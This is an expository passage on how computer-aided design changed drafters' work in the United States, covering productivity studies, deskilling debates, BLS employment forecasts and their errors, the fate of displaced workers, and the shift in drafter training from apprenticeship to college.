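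At most manufacturers, design engineers made a rough drawing of the product, and drafters and detailers then worked out the exact shapes and specifications, according to the chapter *Programmable Automation Technologies* in *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984). This report, a main source for these years, was published by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that advised Congress.

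The drawing then went back and forth between engineers and drafters until it was complete. *The Catch-Up Game* (Walther, 2007), an article by a Canadian consulting engineer, describes engineers marking changes by hand on a printed plan, which drafters redrew to the proper standard.

Drafters spent much of their time drawing things that already existed on paper. To adapt an old building plan for a new client, a drafter had to redraw the whole sheet. Templates helped with doors, windows and electrical symbols, but the drafter still had to draw each one every time it appeared. Changing a drawing's scale meant redrawing everything on it.

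### How computer-aided design works

A CAD program stores a drawing as numbers. It records a straight line as the coordinates of its two ends, and a circle as a center and a radius. To move a shape, the program adds the same two numbers to every point, so (x, y) becomes (x + a, y + b). To enlarge it s times, the program multiplies both coordinates by s. To turn it through an angle θ, the program replaces (x, y) with:

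(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ)

The drafter points to a shape and chooses a command, without needing any of these formulas. Ivan Sutherland demonstrated the idea at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1963 with Sketchpad, a program that let people draw on a screen with a light pen. Early systems like it used most of the power of the largest computers of the time.

Stored shapes made copying almost effortless. A drafter could draw a window once, save it in a library and place it forty times. But an unusual curve that took seconds with a pencil could take much longer on the screen, because the drafter had to build it from the program's lines and arcs.

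Layers let the drafter separate the contents of a drawing, such as walls on one layer and wiring on another. The program can show or hide each layer, much as an office might stack transparent sheets. An electrician's and a plumber's drawings can then use the same walls.

Programs could also do some of the dimensioning. The drafter picked two points, and the program calculated the distance between them and added the number, lines and arrows. The drafter still had to decide which dimensions the workshop needed. Harris's *Productivity Linkages in Computer-Aided Design* uses a 1987 survey of an aerospace company's 250 heaviest CAD users. They gave the dimensioning tool very low ratings and called its procedures "cumbersome and confusing", but gave high ratings to the tools for positioning objects in three dimensions and checking whether parts fit together.

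In a flat drawing, a bolt hole may appear as a circle in one view and as two dashed lines in another, and a simple CAD program doesn't record that they are the same hole. A solid model describes the part in three dimensions. The program can use the model to calculate the part's volume and generate the views the drawing needs, so a change to the hole in the model changes every view of it.

In 1984, solid modeling was among the most complex features of CAD. In 2007, Walther wrote that consulting engineers were only beginning to move to models that produced drawings as a by-product. So until 1990, most drafters who used CAD probably still drew each view separately.

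### Moving one wall

Suppose an architect moves an interior wall by two feet. The wall appears on the floor plan and on four other sheets, which show the lighting, ducts, plumbing and ceilings. A drafter working by hand has to fetch all five originals, erase the wall from each and redraw it. Any lights and ducts in the way have to move too, and some dimensions change. A checker then compares the sheets, and the office sends out new prints. If the drafter forgets the lighting sheet, the electrician will work from a drawing that shows the wall in its old position.

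On a CAD system, all five sheets can use the same floor plan as a background. The drafter moves the wall once and merges the new plan into the other sheets. INPUT's *Improving the Productivity of Engineering and Manufacturing Using CAD/CAM* (1981), a market research report based on interviews with 39 American users in architecture and engineering, describes such shared drawings as one of the main advantages of CAD. The table uses assumed times to show which hours this saves.

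| Step | Minutes on the board | Minutes on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Decide where the wall should go | 60 | 60 |
| Find the five sheets | 20 | 5 |
| Redraw the wall | 150 | 10 |
| Move lights, ducts and pipes | 120 | 60 |
| Correct dimensions and notes | 50 | 20 |
| Check the sheets | 60 | 40 |
| Print and send out | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 490 | 225 |

Redrawing the wall is 15 times as fast on the screen, but the whole revision is only 2.2 times as fast. The architect's decision takes as long as before, and someone still has to notice that a duct now runs through the wall. Most of the saving comes from the drafter's work, especially the simplest part of it. The saving would be smaller if the office kept five separate computer drawings, because the drafter would have to move the wall in each one.

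### From aerospace companies to small offices

Aerospace, car and electronics companies were the main early users because they could pay for the computers and had many similar parts to draw. Boeing started using CAD in the late 1950s. For the 757 and 767 airliners, it used CAD for families of similar parts, such as wing ribs and floor beams. CAD also made cabin layouts, which often differed from one plane to the next, much easier to change.

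Architects and consulting engineers adopted CAD later. INPUT found that they usually needed only one or two workstations at first, but most vendors sold complete systems that cost more than $500,000 and worked best with six to eight workstations. Only 558 such systems were in use in architecture and engineering in 1980. By the end of 1983, the United States had about 32,000 CAD workstations across all industries.

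Prices for computer-aided design systems were falling by then. A powerful minicomputer system still cost about $500,000, but some smaller systems cost $10,000 to $20,000. AutoCAD, which the new company Autodesk released in December 1982, ran on an ordinary personal computer.

The lower price mattered most to people who drew only part of the time. INPUT's average workstation cost about $75,000. Over two and a half years, that came to about $14 an hour for a full-time drafter who used it 2,080 hours a year, and $58 an hour for an engineer who drew for ten hours a week. A $10,000 system would have cost the same engineer less than $8 an hour.

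### Promised and reported productivity

Productivity ratios compare the time a job takes by hand with the time it takes with CAD, so 3:1 means the job takes a third as long with CAD. The table gives the ratios in the two American reports.

| Source of the figure | Work compared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of a British program | Detailing reinforced concrete | Up to 24:1 |
| Auto-trol, a vendor | One drawing without dimensions, 4.5 hours against 35 | 7.8:1 |
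| INPUT's users, before buying | All work, average expected | 3.2:1 |
| INPUT's users, after buying | All work, average achieved | 3.6:1 |
| INPUT's users, after buying | Drafting only | About 6:1 |
| INPUT's users, after buying | Drawings that several people share | Nearly 10:1 |
| OTA | Range of comparisons | 0.5:1 to 100:1 |
| OTA | Typical comparisons | 2:1 to 6:1 |

The users' average was slightly better than they had expected, but individual results ranged from just over 1:1 to 7:1. Auto-trol's drawing omitted dimensions, which CAD handled poorly. Users reported smaller gains in engineering analysis and early design, where decisions take up much of the time. OTA warned that many comparisons covered a single narrow task and left out the time spent setting up the machine, handling files and recovering from failures.

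Even the users' figures probably overstate CAD's benefits. The users usually compared the number of drawings they produced with their standards for manual work, and they didn't count the labor of introducing the system. All 39 had already chosen CAD, and many had spent around half a million dollars on it, so they had reason to think well of it. For a smaller-scale comparison, the president of a Connecticut firm that OTA visited said CAD made designing molds for plastic parts about twice as fast. The firm could receive specifications on a Saturday morning and plan to send back drawings that evening.

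A large gain in speed did not guarantee a large saving. INPUT's example adds $29,000 in start-up costs to the $75,000 workstation, which comes to $20 an hour over 5,200 hours of use. Running it, including the operator's labor, costs another $50. A drafter working by hand costs $20 an hour, so the workstation has to replace 3.5 hours of manual work in every hour to pay for itself in two and a half years:

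($20 + $50) / $20 = 3.5

The average user barely met this target, with a ratio of 3.6:1. Many firms had other reasons to buy, including a shortage of qualified drafters and clients who wanted bids quickly.

In a large organization, waiting for workstations could reduce the gain further. The aerospace company that Harris describes had about 1,500 designers and 300 workstations. Its 250 heaviest users spent an average of 27.8 hours a week on CAD and another 3.5 hours waiting for a free workstation. If they worked at 3.6 times their manual speed on CAD and could do nothing useful while they waited, their overall speed was about 3.2 times their manual speed.

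Harris argues that faster individual work may not make the whole organization more productive. CAD brought in programmers, trainers and maintenance staff, whose pay also belongs in the calculation. Designers complained that they got less informal help from supervisors and senior colleagues than they had at the drawing boards. But Harris had no productivity measurements for the teams or the company, and offers these effects as hypotheses. Medland and Inglis, of Brunel University in England, also wrote that a way to measure CAD's total benefits was still needed.

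Old habits reduced the gains too. *Mismatched metaphor* (1997), a study of people using a CAD system, found that they worked as if they still had a T-square and overlooked powerful commands that had no equivalent on the drawing board. A drafter who draws forty windows one by one gains little from software that can copy them.

### Why engineers began to draw and drafters began to design

At first, CAD often separated engineers from drawing even more. In INPUT's survey, 69 percent of firms gave the workstations to specialists, either drafters with CAD training or engineers who worked on them full time. Only 19 percent gave them to the engineers in charge of a project or design, and the rest did both. The workstations were too expensive to leave idle, and specialists worked faster. At one large firm in the Southeast, specialists reached a productivity ratio of 3.5:1, while engineers and architects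 who used CAD occasionally reached about 2:1.

The firm still thought it worthwhile to train any engineer or architect who wanted to use the system. People who knew what CAD could do gave the central drafting staff better sketches and instructions and became less reluctant to use it themselves. The firm admitted that these benefits were hard to measure.

Cheaper workstations later weakened the case for specialist drafters. Suppose an engineer costs $40 an hour and a drafter $20. For a small change, the engineer spends 20 minutes marking up a print, the drafter spends 30 minutes on the drawing, and the engineer checks it for 10 minutes. The labor costs $30. If the engineer would need two hours to make the change on a drawing board, at a cost of $80, it makes sense to leave it to the drafter. If the engineer can make it on a screen in 25 minutes, the labor costs about $17, and there are no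 instructions for a drafter to misread.

OTA expected this shift as early as 1984. Its chapter *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* predicted that employers would have less reason to delegate drafting as more people got workstations and the programs became easier to use.

Software also led drafters to take on design work. According to Walther, other companies began to sell add-on programs for AutoCAD and similar products that carried out design tasks in fields such as land development and electrical work. Drafters already knew the main program, so they began to do some of the design, while engineers used the same tools to produce their own drawings. Walther writes from his experience as a consultant and gives no figures, so his account doesn't show how often the two jobs merged.

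CAD did not necessarily leave drafters with less work in the 1980s. Tupperware hired more drafters after it adopted CAD because their department could produce more. Salzman (1989), in *Computer-aided design*, found that employment of drafters in the aerospace and car industries rose as companies adopted CAD, contrary to many forecasts. CAD may not have caused the increase, since military orders and more complicated products also created work for drawing offices, and growing companies may have been more willing to buy new equipment.

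### Did CAD make drafters less skilled?

Mike Cooley, an engineer at the British company Lucas Aerospace and a leader of the drafters' union, feared that CAD would do to designers what time-and-motion studies had done to factory workers. In *Architect or Bee?* (1980), he argued that employers would use CAD to divide design into small, measured tasks and make people work at the machine's pace, and that drafters would lose the judgment that came from years of practical work. In *Automation and the Design Process*, Giordano (1992) expected automation to change drafting and design perhaps more than any other work.

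Some evidence supports Cooley. In 1984 OTA published four case studies of workplaces that used computerized equipment, including a large aircraft manufacturer. CAD there had removed routine work, reduced errors and let engineers try more alternatives. But the company planned to link its computer systems so that it could make most decisions early in the design. According to OTA's *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment*, engineers working early in the design would have broader and more interesting jobs, while those working later would have less room for creative work. One company official expected that "the ingenuity of the craft will have been removed".

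This case is only weak evidence about drafters. Two researchers spent three to eight days at each large company and interviewed a small, nonrandom sample of people. The CAD findings are mainly about engineers, and many describe what managers planned to do. OTA also chose companies that were leading users of automation, which may have reorganized their work more than others did.

Harris found a similar division of work in practice. More than 60 percent of the designers who built three-dimensional models at his aerospace company spent at least 80 percent of their time doing so. But such specialization doesn't prove deskilling. The company's designers thought it took almost a year to become proficient at three-dimensional modeling.

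Learning times are among the better evidence against Cooley. INPUT's users reported that a qualified drafter needed two to four weeks of training to work as fast on the screen as on paper, and 6 to 36 weeks to become fully proficient. Heavy users in Harris's study said that becoming proficient on CAD took 9.4 months on average, while designers at 25 industrial sites in Canada said it took 4.7 months. OTA found that employers tended to retrain their existing drafters. If CAD had made drafting easy, they could have hired cheaper beginners instead. They may have retrained people partly out of loyalty, but they also needed workers who knew what a correct drawing looked like.

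Skill at drawing by hand did lose value, even if the new job was just as difficult. A drafter with beautiful lettering and even lines no longer had an advantage, because every operator's lines looked the same. INPUT's users said that older employees feared losing skills they had spent years acquiring, and that established drafters disliked giving up their personal flourishes.

Salzman's other objection is that design is hard to automate fully. Software can contain mistakes, and products keep changing. Automating a design process can also make it harder to invent something new, because a program that handles familiar products well may not suit an unfamiliar one. Companies that sold new products therefore had reason to keep people with judgment, though many of them could be engineers rather than drafters.

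How much skill a job required depended heavily on how managers divided the work. OTA saw this among machinists in seven small metalworking shops, where computer programs now guided the cutting tools. Skilled machinists who only watched the machine found the work dull, while those who also wrote some of the programs liked it. Drafters who only entered other people's corrections were in much the same position as the machinists who only watched, but drafters who used the add-on programs to lay out pipes or roads had more skilled jobs than before.

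### Shifts, pay and access to workstations

Cooley also warned that employers would want designers to work shifts so that costly machines did not stand idle. In INPUT's example, equipment and start-up costs come to $20 an hour with one shift. A second shift would reduce this to $10 and lower the productivity ratio needed to pay for the machine from 3.5 to 3.0, if other costs stayed the same.

This gave unions some room to bargain over pay. With a 25 percent premium for evening work, a $20-an-hour drafter would cost $5 more per hour in the evening, or an average of $2.50 more per hour across both shifts. The necessary ratio would be about 3.1, so the employer would still be better off than with one shift.

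Working in shifts would also have shortened the wait for a workstation. Harris assumes that each of the aerospace company's 300 workstations was in use 40 hours a week. A second shift would have doubled the hours available, but some designers would have had to work in the evening, when the engineers they needed to consult might have gone home.

OTA found that in American manufacturing as a whole, unions generally tried to make new technology easier on workers rather than stop it. Unions could also negotiate working conditions at the screen. OTA thought that better workstations, suitable lighting and frequent breaks could partly control eyestrain and poor posture. It found stronger evidence of stress among clerical workers who spent long periods at a screen than among people who used CAD as one of several tools and still made their own decisions.

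Personal computers removed most of the financial reason for running more than one shift. A $10,000 workstation used for two and a half years costs about $1.90 an hour with one shift and about $1 with two. The saving of roughly $1 an hour is less than the $2.50 average cost of the evening premium, so an employer with enough desks would do better to buy another computer.

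## Drafters' jobs since the 1980s and what displaced workers lost

The United States had about 326,000 drafters in 1984 and 296,000 in 2000, a fall of only 9 percent while offices were moving from drawing boards to computers. The CAD users in INPUT's survey worked 3.6 times as fast as before on average. If every drafter had gained that much between 1984 and 2000, keeping 296,000 of them busy would have required about 3.3 times as many drawings. The actual increase in drawings was probably smaller, since some drafters already had CAD in 1984 and INPUT's figure was probably too high. Even so, anyone forecasting drafters' jobs had to guess both how much labor each drawing would take and how many drawings people would want.

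### What forecasters expected

By 1980 the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected automation to hurt drafters. The General Accounting Office's *Advances In Automation Prompt Concern Over Increased U.S. Unemployment* (1982), a report by the audit office of Congress, lists them among 33 such occupations from the Bureau's career handbook. The list also includes typesetters and projectionists, the latter an occupation that had gained from sound film fifty years earlier. The Bureau still expected 22 of the 33 occupations to grow for other reasons. It made no separate estimate of automation's effect on any of them.

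In 1984, *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* predicted that CAD would reduce demand for drafters unless companies did much more design work. It expected the decline to be slow, partly because employers were retraining the drafters they had. It also reported that car and aircraft manufacturers were starting to send design specifications to their suppliers by computer, which could reduce the suppliers' need for drafters. It added that manufacturers might hand their drawings to specialist firms that could do the work with fewer people.

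The same chapter summarizes a 1984 study by the economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin, who modeled how much labor industries would need as they bought computers and other goods from each other. They concluded that computers were unlikely to cause significant unemployment before 2000, because making the new equipment would create jobs and the labor force would grow more slowly. They assumed that workers could switch to the occupations and industries that needed them, so their study is of little use in predicting what happens to a drafter who loses a job and can't switch.

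In November 1985, the Bureau published Silvestri and Lukasiewicz's *Occupational employment projections*, which forecast that the number of drafters would rise 11 percent by 1995, from 345,000 to 384,000. They expected total employment to grow by 15 percent, the number of architects by 27 percent and the number of engineers by 36 percent. Drafters would gain jobs but become a smaller share of the workforce.

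Silvestri and Lukasiewicz also gave a low forecast of 366,000 drafters and a high one of 400,000. The three forecasts assumed different rates of growth for the economy and its industries, but the same mix of occupations within each industry. The range therefore left out the main uncertainty about CAD, which was how many drafters an industry of a given size would still need. They warned that the true range was wider, and the Bureau later counted about 315,000 drafters in 1995, well below even the low forecast.

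Part of the gap came from the starting figure for 1984, which the Bureau later reduced from 345,000 to 326,000. Its first estimate relied partly on older surveys that it had converted to a new classification. The 1995 count of drafters was 30,000 below the first estimate and 11,000 below the revised one.

### Why the forecasts were too high

To forecast an occupation, the Bureau first forecasts employment in each industry and then the share of that industry's workers who will be in the occupation:

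drafters = sum over all industries of (industry employment × drafters' share of it)

The Bureau later tested both parts of its forecasts by recalculating them twice, once with actual industry employment and once with the actual shares. The table shows the results for drafters. The forecast for 1995 is lower than the published 384,000 because the Bureau restated it to match the revised count for 1984. The figures for the second forecast come from *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections* (Alpert and Auyer, 2003). Each error is a percentage of the actual number.

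| | 1984 to 1995 | 1988 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafters in the first year | 326,000 | 319,000 |
| Forecast for the last year | 367,000 | 358,000 |
| Actual number in the last year | 315,000 | 296,000 |
| Error | 16.8% | 21.0% |
| Error with correct industry employment | 3.4% | 25.1% |
| Error with correct shares | 10.9% | 6.3% |

The first forecast failed mainly because the Bureau misjudged employment in the industries. It had expected manufacturing employment to grow slowly, but cuts in defense spending and growing imports helped reduce it. With the right industry figures, the forecast for drafters would have been nearly correct.

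The second forecast failed because industries needed fewer drafters for their size than the Bureau had expected. Correcting the industry figures makes the forecast less accurate, because the industries that employed drafters did better overall than the Bureau had assumed. If those industries had employed drafters in the proportions the Bureau predicted, there would have been about 370,000 drafters in 2000, or 74,000 more than there were.

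The Bureau's caution explains part of this error. For the 1995 forecast, its analysts treated a change of 10 to 20 percent in an occupation's share of an industry as significant, and anything larger as very significant. They later raised these thresholds to 35 and 50 percent. The forecasts for 2000 were still too cautious. Of the 338 occupations Alpert and Auyer checked, 106 had lost jobs, but the Bureau had predicted losses for only 32 of those. The average error was 23.2 percent, so the error for drafters was fairly typical.

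The Bureau also overestimated the effect of machines on some jobs. It expected bar-code readers to hold down the number of cashiers, but that number grew by 42 percent. It forecast a 44 percent fall in the number of electrical and electronic assemblers, but that number rose by 4 percent. Assuming more automation in every occupation would therefore have made some of the forecasts worse.

Secretaries are a closer comparison for drafters. The Bureau expected 385,000 more of them by 2000, not counting legal and medical secretaries, but the number fell by 59,000. Alpert and Auyer attribute the fall mainly to office technology, which let one secretary work for several managers and let managers do more of their own word processing and filing. CAD could similarly let one drafter work for more engineers and architects, and let them do more of their own drafting.

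### What reduced the number of drafters

The next table compares drafters with civil and mechanical engineers, two groups whose work produces many drawings. It leaves out electrical engineers because the Bureau began counting computer engineers separately in 1989, so the numbers of electrical engineers before and after that year are hard to compare.

| Year | Drafters | Civil and mechanical engineers | Drafters per 100 of these engineers |
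|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 326,000 | 419,000 | 78 |
| 1988 | 319,000 | 411,000 | 78 |
| 1995 | 315,000 | 421,000 | 75 |
| 2000 | 296,000 | 429,000 | 69 |

The ratio hardly changed in the 1980s and fell fastest after 1995. This timing fits the Bureau's forecasting errors, since its first forecast of drafters' shares was nearly right and its second was far too high. It also fits the gradual spread of cheap personal computers, though the counts come from two separate evaluations, so small differences may mean little.

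Construction cycles can't explain the fall in drafters' jobs between 1988 and 2000. A lack of building work should have reduced the number of architects and civil engineers too, but over those years the number of architects rose from 86,000 to 105,000 and the number of civil engineers from 186,000 to 206,000.

Some drafters certainly lost their jobs because manufacturing shrank. The Bureau had expected employment in aerospace manufacturing to grow by 0.3 percent a year from 1988 to 2000, but it fell by 3.9 percent a year, or about 38 percent in total. Aerospace companies had also been among the first to use CAD. A drafter who lost a job at one of them in 1993 might have lost it because of a canceled contract, CAD or both, and the national counts don't separate these cases.

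Some of the jobs that manufacturers cut may have moved to other American employers. If a factory closed its drawing office and sent the work to an engineering firm, the Bureau would record a loss in manufacturing and a gain in engineering services. *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* reports that this shift had already begun among engineering and science technicians. Manufacturers employed almost 53 percent of them in 1970 and almost 48 percent in 1978, while the share in services rose from just over 20 percent to almost 24 percent. By 2025, architectural and engineering firms employed 49 percent of drafters, and manufacturers employed 21 percent.

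Drafting could also move abroad once drawings were computer files. In 1983 an official of the aircraft maker Lockheed described sending CAD models by satellite between four of its companies, so that one plant could design a part, another could program the machines and a third could make it. A computer system at Ford linked its engineers in Europe and the United States. Companies could use similar links to send drafting to countries with lower wages.

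The number of drafting jobs that went abroad is unknown. The Bureau's counts cover only jobs in the United States and don't record where lost work went. The test of its forecasts can't distinguish offshoring from engineers doing their own drawing, because in both cases a firm keeps its engineers and employs fewer drafters. Offshoring may therefore account for some of the 74,000 drafters missing in 2000.

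Still, CAD is the most likely main cause of the falling ratio. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' current career guide, *Drafters*, attributes the expected decline in many types of drafting to CAD and building information modeling (BIM), in which architects, engineers and builders share a digital model of a building. These programs make drafters more productive and let engineers and architects do many tasks that drafters used to do. The guide doesn't estimate how many jobs either effect has eliminated, and it doesn't mention foreign competition.

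Job losses since 2000 are harder to measure because the Bureau adopted a new classification around then and has revised it twice since. The guide lists 180,200 drafters in 2025, 39 percent fewer than the 296,000 in 2000, but that difference reflects both lost jobs and changes in who counts as a drafter. New job titles may also have affected the count. In the early 1980s, one research center hired technicians as "CAD/CAM operators" to do work it might otherwise have sent to outside drafters, and census takers could easily have failed to count them as drafters.

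### The newest projection

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of drafters will grow by 1,100, or 1 percent, from 2025 to 2035. It projects that employment in all occupations will grow by 3 percent, or 5.9 million jobs (*Employment Projections*, 2026). The 2024 figures in the table come from the edition of the Bureau's *Drafters* published a year before the current one.

| Specialty | Jobs in 2024 | Jobs in 2025 | Projected for 2035 | Change, 2025 to 2035 |
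|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural and civil | 110,500 | 104,100 | 109,500 | +5% |
| Mechanical | 42,900 | 42,100 | 39,600 | −6% |
| Electrical and electronics | 21,600 | 18,900 | 18,200 | −3% |
| Other | 17,100 | 15,200 | 14,100 | −7% |
| All drafters | 192,100 | 180,200 | 181,400 | +1% |

All the growth is in architectural and civil drafting. According to the Bureau, this is because engineers and architects use these drafters more in the early stages of design, when many decisions are still open. Mechanical drafters usually work out the details of parts and machines, and the Bureau expects them to lose the most jobs.

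In the previous edition, the Bureau projected that the number of drafters would fall by only 600 over the decade, to 191,500 in 2034. The 2025 count is already 11,300 below that 2034 figure. The 2024 and 2025 counts are both survey estimates, so sampling error could explain part of the one-year drop of 6 percent. Such errors matter more in a small specialty like electrical and electronics drafting, where employment fell by 12.5 percent.

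The Bureau's record is another reason to doubt even 1 percent growth. Its two earlier forecasts also predicted growth, but the number of drafters fell. If the projection for 2035 is too high by the same percentage as the one for 2000, there will be about 150,000 drafters, 17 percent fewer than in 2025. With the smaller error of the 1995 forecast, there will be about 155,000. Two errors are too few to establish a bias, however, and the Bureau has since encouraged its analysts to expect larger changes.

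Although drafting is shrinking, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 14,400 openings for drafters a year, nearly all of them to replace people who change occupation or stop working. The median drafter earned $68,090 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all occupations. Electrical and electronics drafters had the highest median, at $76,870, even though their numbers are falling.

### How many drafters were displaced?

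The decline in the number of drafters doesn't show how many lost their jobs. The 14,400 yearly openings equal about 8 percent of current employment. If a similar share of drafters left the occupation each year in the 1990s, about 25,000 people left per year, while the total fell by about 2,000. Employers could have achieved the entire decline by hiring fewer newcomers.

The adjustment almost certainly wasn't that smooth. An aircraft plant could dismiss its drafters while an architect in another state was looking for one, so the number of people displaced between 1988 and 2000 could be lower than the net loss of 23,000 jobs or much higher. Theater musicians didn't have the protection of a gradual decline, because half their jobs disappeared within a few years.

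There seems to be no follow-up study of displaced drafters like those of Washington's theater musicians and the telephone operators. In 1982 the General Accounting Office found no recent comprehensive research on what happened to workers displaced by automation in any occupation, after identifying more than 1,500 documents on automation and employment and reviewing over 100 of them in detail. The best evidence about drafters therefore comes from similar workers and from studies of many occupations together.

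### New York's typesetters

The closest case the General Accounting Office found was a small study of typesetters in New York City. Like drafters, typesetters did skilled, fairly well-paid work arranging material precisely on a page. They prepared text one line at a time with the older hand and semiautomatic methods. With electronic phototypesetting, an operator typed the text and chose the size and style of the letters, a computer arranged the text in columns on a screen, and a photographic machine could produce entire pages.

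Automation displaced more than 1,000 typesetters in the city, and the study covered 44 of them. Many had trouble finding work that paid as much as their old jobs or used their specialized skills. Their age and reluctance or inability to move made the search harder. Some also struggled with retraining. The researchers concluded that government training, unemployment payments and job placement were inadequate, unavailable or unsuitable for these workers. They also found private help inadequate.

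The 44 were at most about 4 percent of those displaced, so their problems may not have been typical. For example, if the researchers found them through a union or an assistance program, they would have missed many people who had quickly found other work. The audit office's summary also gives no figure for the typesetters' lost pay, and the office says it did not verify most of the material it used.

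Drafters probably had better prospects than typesetters, because much more of their occupation survived. The Bureau counted 39,000 operators of typesetting and composing machines in 1988 and expected 45,000 in 2000, but only 13,000 remained that year. The projection had the largest percentage error of any occupation that Alpert and Auyer examined. Drafters who learned CAD could often look for another drafting job, while typesetters who learned the new machines were competing for work in an occupation that soon lost two-thirds of its jobs.

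### Swedish workers in declining occupations

In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (2023), Per-Anders Edin and colleagues measured the long-term losses from occupational decline for a much larger group. They used administrative records on the whole Swedish workforce to follow people who were working in the mid-1980s, and compared those whose occupations later declined sharply with similar workers in other occupations.

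One difficulty is that ambitious workers might avoid an occupation they expect to shrink, and those who remain would then earn less even without the decline. Edin and colleagues therefore used the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecasts from the 1980s to identify declines that experts had not expected, since workers probably had not foreseen them either.

Between 1986 and 2013, workers in declining occupations earned about 2 to 5 percent less than similar workers did on average, a loss of about 7 to 17 months of average pay over the 28 years. Those who had earned the least within their occupations lost about 8 to 11 percent. Lower employment, more unemployment and more time in retraining accounted for part of the losses.

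These losses are fairly small compared with those of the two Washington organists who were earning about 60 percent of their old pay a year after dismissal. But the Swedish averages cover everyone who started in a declining occupation, including people who kept their jobs until retirement or left for better ones. A dismissed worker could lose far more than 5 percent. Most of the occupations also declined more slowly than theater music did, so workers had more time to adjust, and Sweden offered more public retraining than the United States.

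The Swedish study's most relevant result for drafters may be the difference between high and low earners. A senior drafter who understood how a product fitted together could move toward design, while someone who mainly copied and corrected drawings had less to offer another employer. The study shows that an average can hide large differences within one occupation, though it doesn't show that this pattern occurred in drafting.

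### Losing a job when its skill requirements have changed

In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, also published in 2023, J. Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska studied people who had lost their jobs. They used a very large collection of American online job advertisements to measure how much each occupation's skill requirements had changed, and compared these changes with the earnings of workers displaced from those occupations. Workers' earnings fell more when the technology in their old occupation had changed more. Braxton and Taska estimate that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss.

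The 45 percent is a share of the earnings that displaced workers lost, not of their total earnings. If they earned an average of $10,000 a year less after losing their jobs, technological change would account for $4,500 of that, and other causes, such as the loss of seniority, would account for the rest.

Employers often change what they require when they create new jobs. A worker without the latest skills may therefore keep an old position but, after losing it, be unable to get a new one in the same occupation. Such workers move to lower-paying occupations where their existing skills are still useful. In the 1990s, for example, a drafter who had worked only at a drawing board might have kept the same job for years, but another firm would probably have wanted someone who already knew CAD.

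The estimate covers many occupations in recent years, so it can't be applied directly to drafters of the 1980s and 1990s. Many employers retrained their drafters when they bought CAD, so some drafters who later lost their jobs already knew how to use it. The study also measures what happens after job loss from any cause. For example, CAD could increase the pay loss of a drafter whose factory closed because of imports.

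How much a displaced drafter loses also depends on which other jobs are available. In 1985, Silvestri and Lukasiewicz expected rapid growth among engineering technicians, who do work related to drafting and often need similar training. But in electronics, the biggest technical field, the number of electrical and electronics technicians rose only from 341,000 in 1988 to 351,000 in 2000, although the Bureau had forecast 471,000.

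Current wages give a rough idea of how such moves might affect pay. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median surveying and mapping technician earns $54,240, about 20 percent less than the median drafter. A civil engineering technician earns $64,950, or 5 percent less, and a mechanical engineering technician earns $74,510, or 9 percent more. Since these medians include people with years of experience, a former drafter starting out in one of these jobs would probably earn less than the median.

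## How entry to drafting moved from high school and apprenticeship to college

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has published career advice since the 1940s, mainly in its *Occupational Outlook Handbook*. These publications show that employers wanted drafters with some training after high school well before CAD reached most drawing offices. Later, the other ways into the occupation gradually disappeared.

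### What the government advised new drafters

Howard Rosen's *Employment Outlook For Technicians* (1953), a Bureau report for veterans and students, covered draftsmen together with engineering aids, laboratory technicians and electronic technicians. Ten years before Sketchpad, the first program for drawing on a screen, Rosen wrote that technicians usually needed about two years of training after high school.

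In practice, people could enter drafting in many other ways. Most draftsmen began as copyists or tracers, which took relatively little knowledge or skill. Some served an apprenticeship of more than two years, usually starting between the ages of 17 and 22. A few technical high schools prepared students for beginners' jobs, and some workers qualified through experience alone. When draftsmen were scarce during the Korean War, at least one large aircraft company advertised for student draftsmen and offered to pay them while they learned.

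The table shows how the advice changed. The 1979 description comes from *Occupational Projections and Training Data* (Neary, Griffin and Hecker, 1979), which used the work of the Handbook's economists. The 1980 description comes from a Bureau of Labor Statistics leaflet, *Jobs for Which You Probably Will Need Some College or Specialized Training* (1980). The later rows come from editions of the Handbook.

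| Year | Recommended preparation | High school alone a possible route? | Apprenticeship mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | About two years of training after high school | Yes, at some technical high schools | Yes |
| 1979 and 1980 | Specialized training at a technical institute, college, or vocational or technical high school | Yes | Yes, three or four years |
| 1992 | Training after high school, which employers prefer | No | No |
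| 2004 and 2008 | At least two years of training after high school, plus CAD experience | No | No |
| 2025 | Typically an associate's degree, sometimes a certificate or diploma | No | No |

The advice changed most between 1980 and 1992, when it dropped high school and apprenticeship as ways to enter drafting. CAD was spreading in those years, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1992) reported that drafters still did much of their work by hand, partly because of the cost of CAD systems. The preference for two years of training predates the 2000s, although the 2004 and 2008 editions state it more firmly than earlier ones.

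Some of the apparent tightening may come from the Handbook's format. Older editions described several routes in a paragraph. By 2012 the Bureau of Labor Statistics also listed an associate's degree as the single entry-level education for drafters. A student would have seen a firmer requirement even if employers had not changed their hiring.

### How schools replaced employers as trainers

*Technician Manpower 1966-80* (Crowley, 1970) drew on the Bureau's interviews with companies that employed many technicians. These companies most wanted graduates of post-high-school technical programs. They promoted workers from other jobs mainly when they couldn't find enough people with that training.

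Promotion was still the largest source of new technicians in 1965. Many of those promoted had studied part-time at night, and others had left college without finishing. The table compares the sources of new technicians in 1965 with those Crowley expected from 1966 to 1979 if recent trends continued.

| Source of new technicians | 1965 | Projected, 1966 to 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion from other jobs | 33% | 9% |
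| Technical programs after high school | 27% | 57% |
| Employers' own training programs | 20% | 13% |
| Four-year colleges, including dropouts | 10% | 11% |
| Federal job training | 8% | 7% |
| Armed forces | 2% | 2% |

Draftsmen made up only about three in ten of these technicians, so their percentages may have been different. The projection also doesn't show what happened after 1965. But Crowley cites several studies in which employers trained fewer people as more graduates became available. Employers had a reason to prefer college training even if the work had not become harder, because a company that trains a beginner pays for the lessons and may then lose the worker to a competitor, while students and taxpayers pay for training at a community college.

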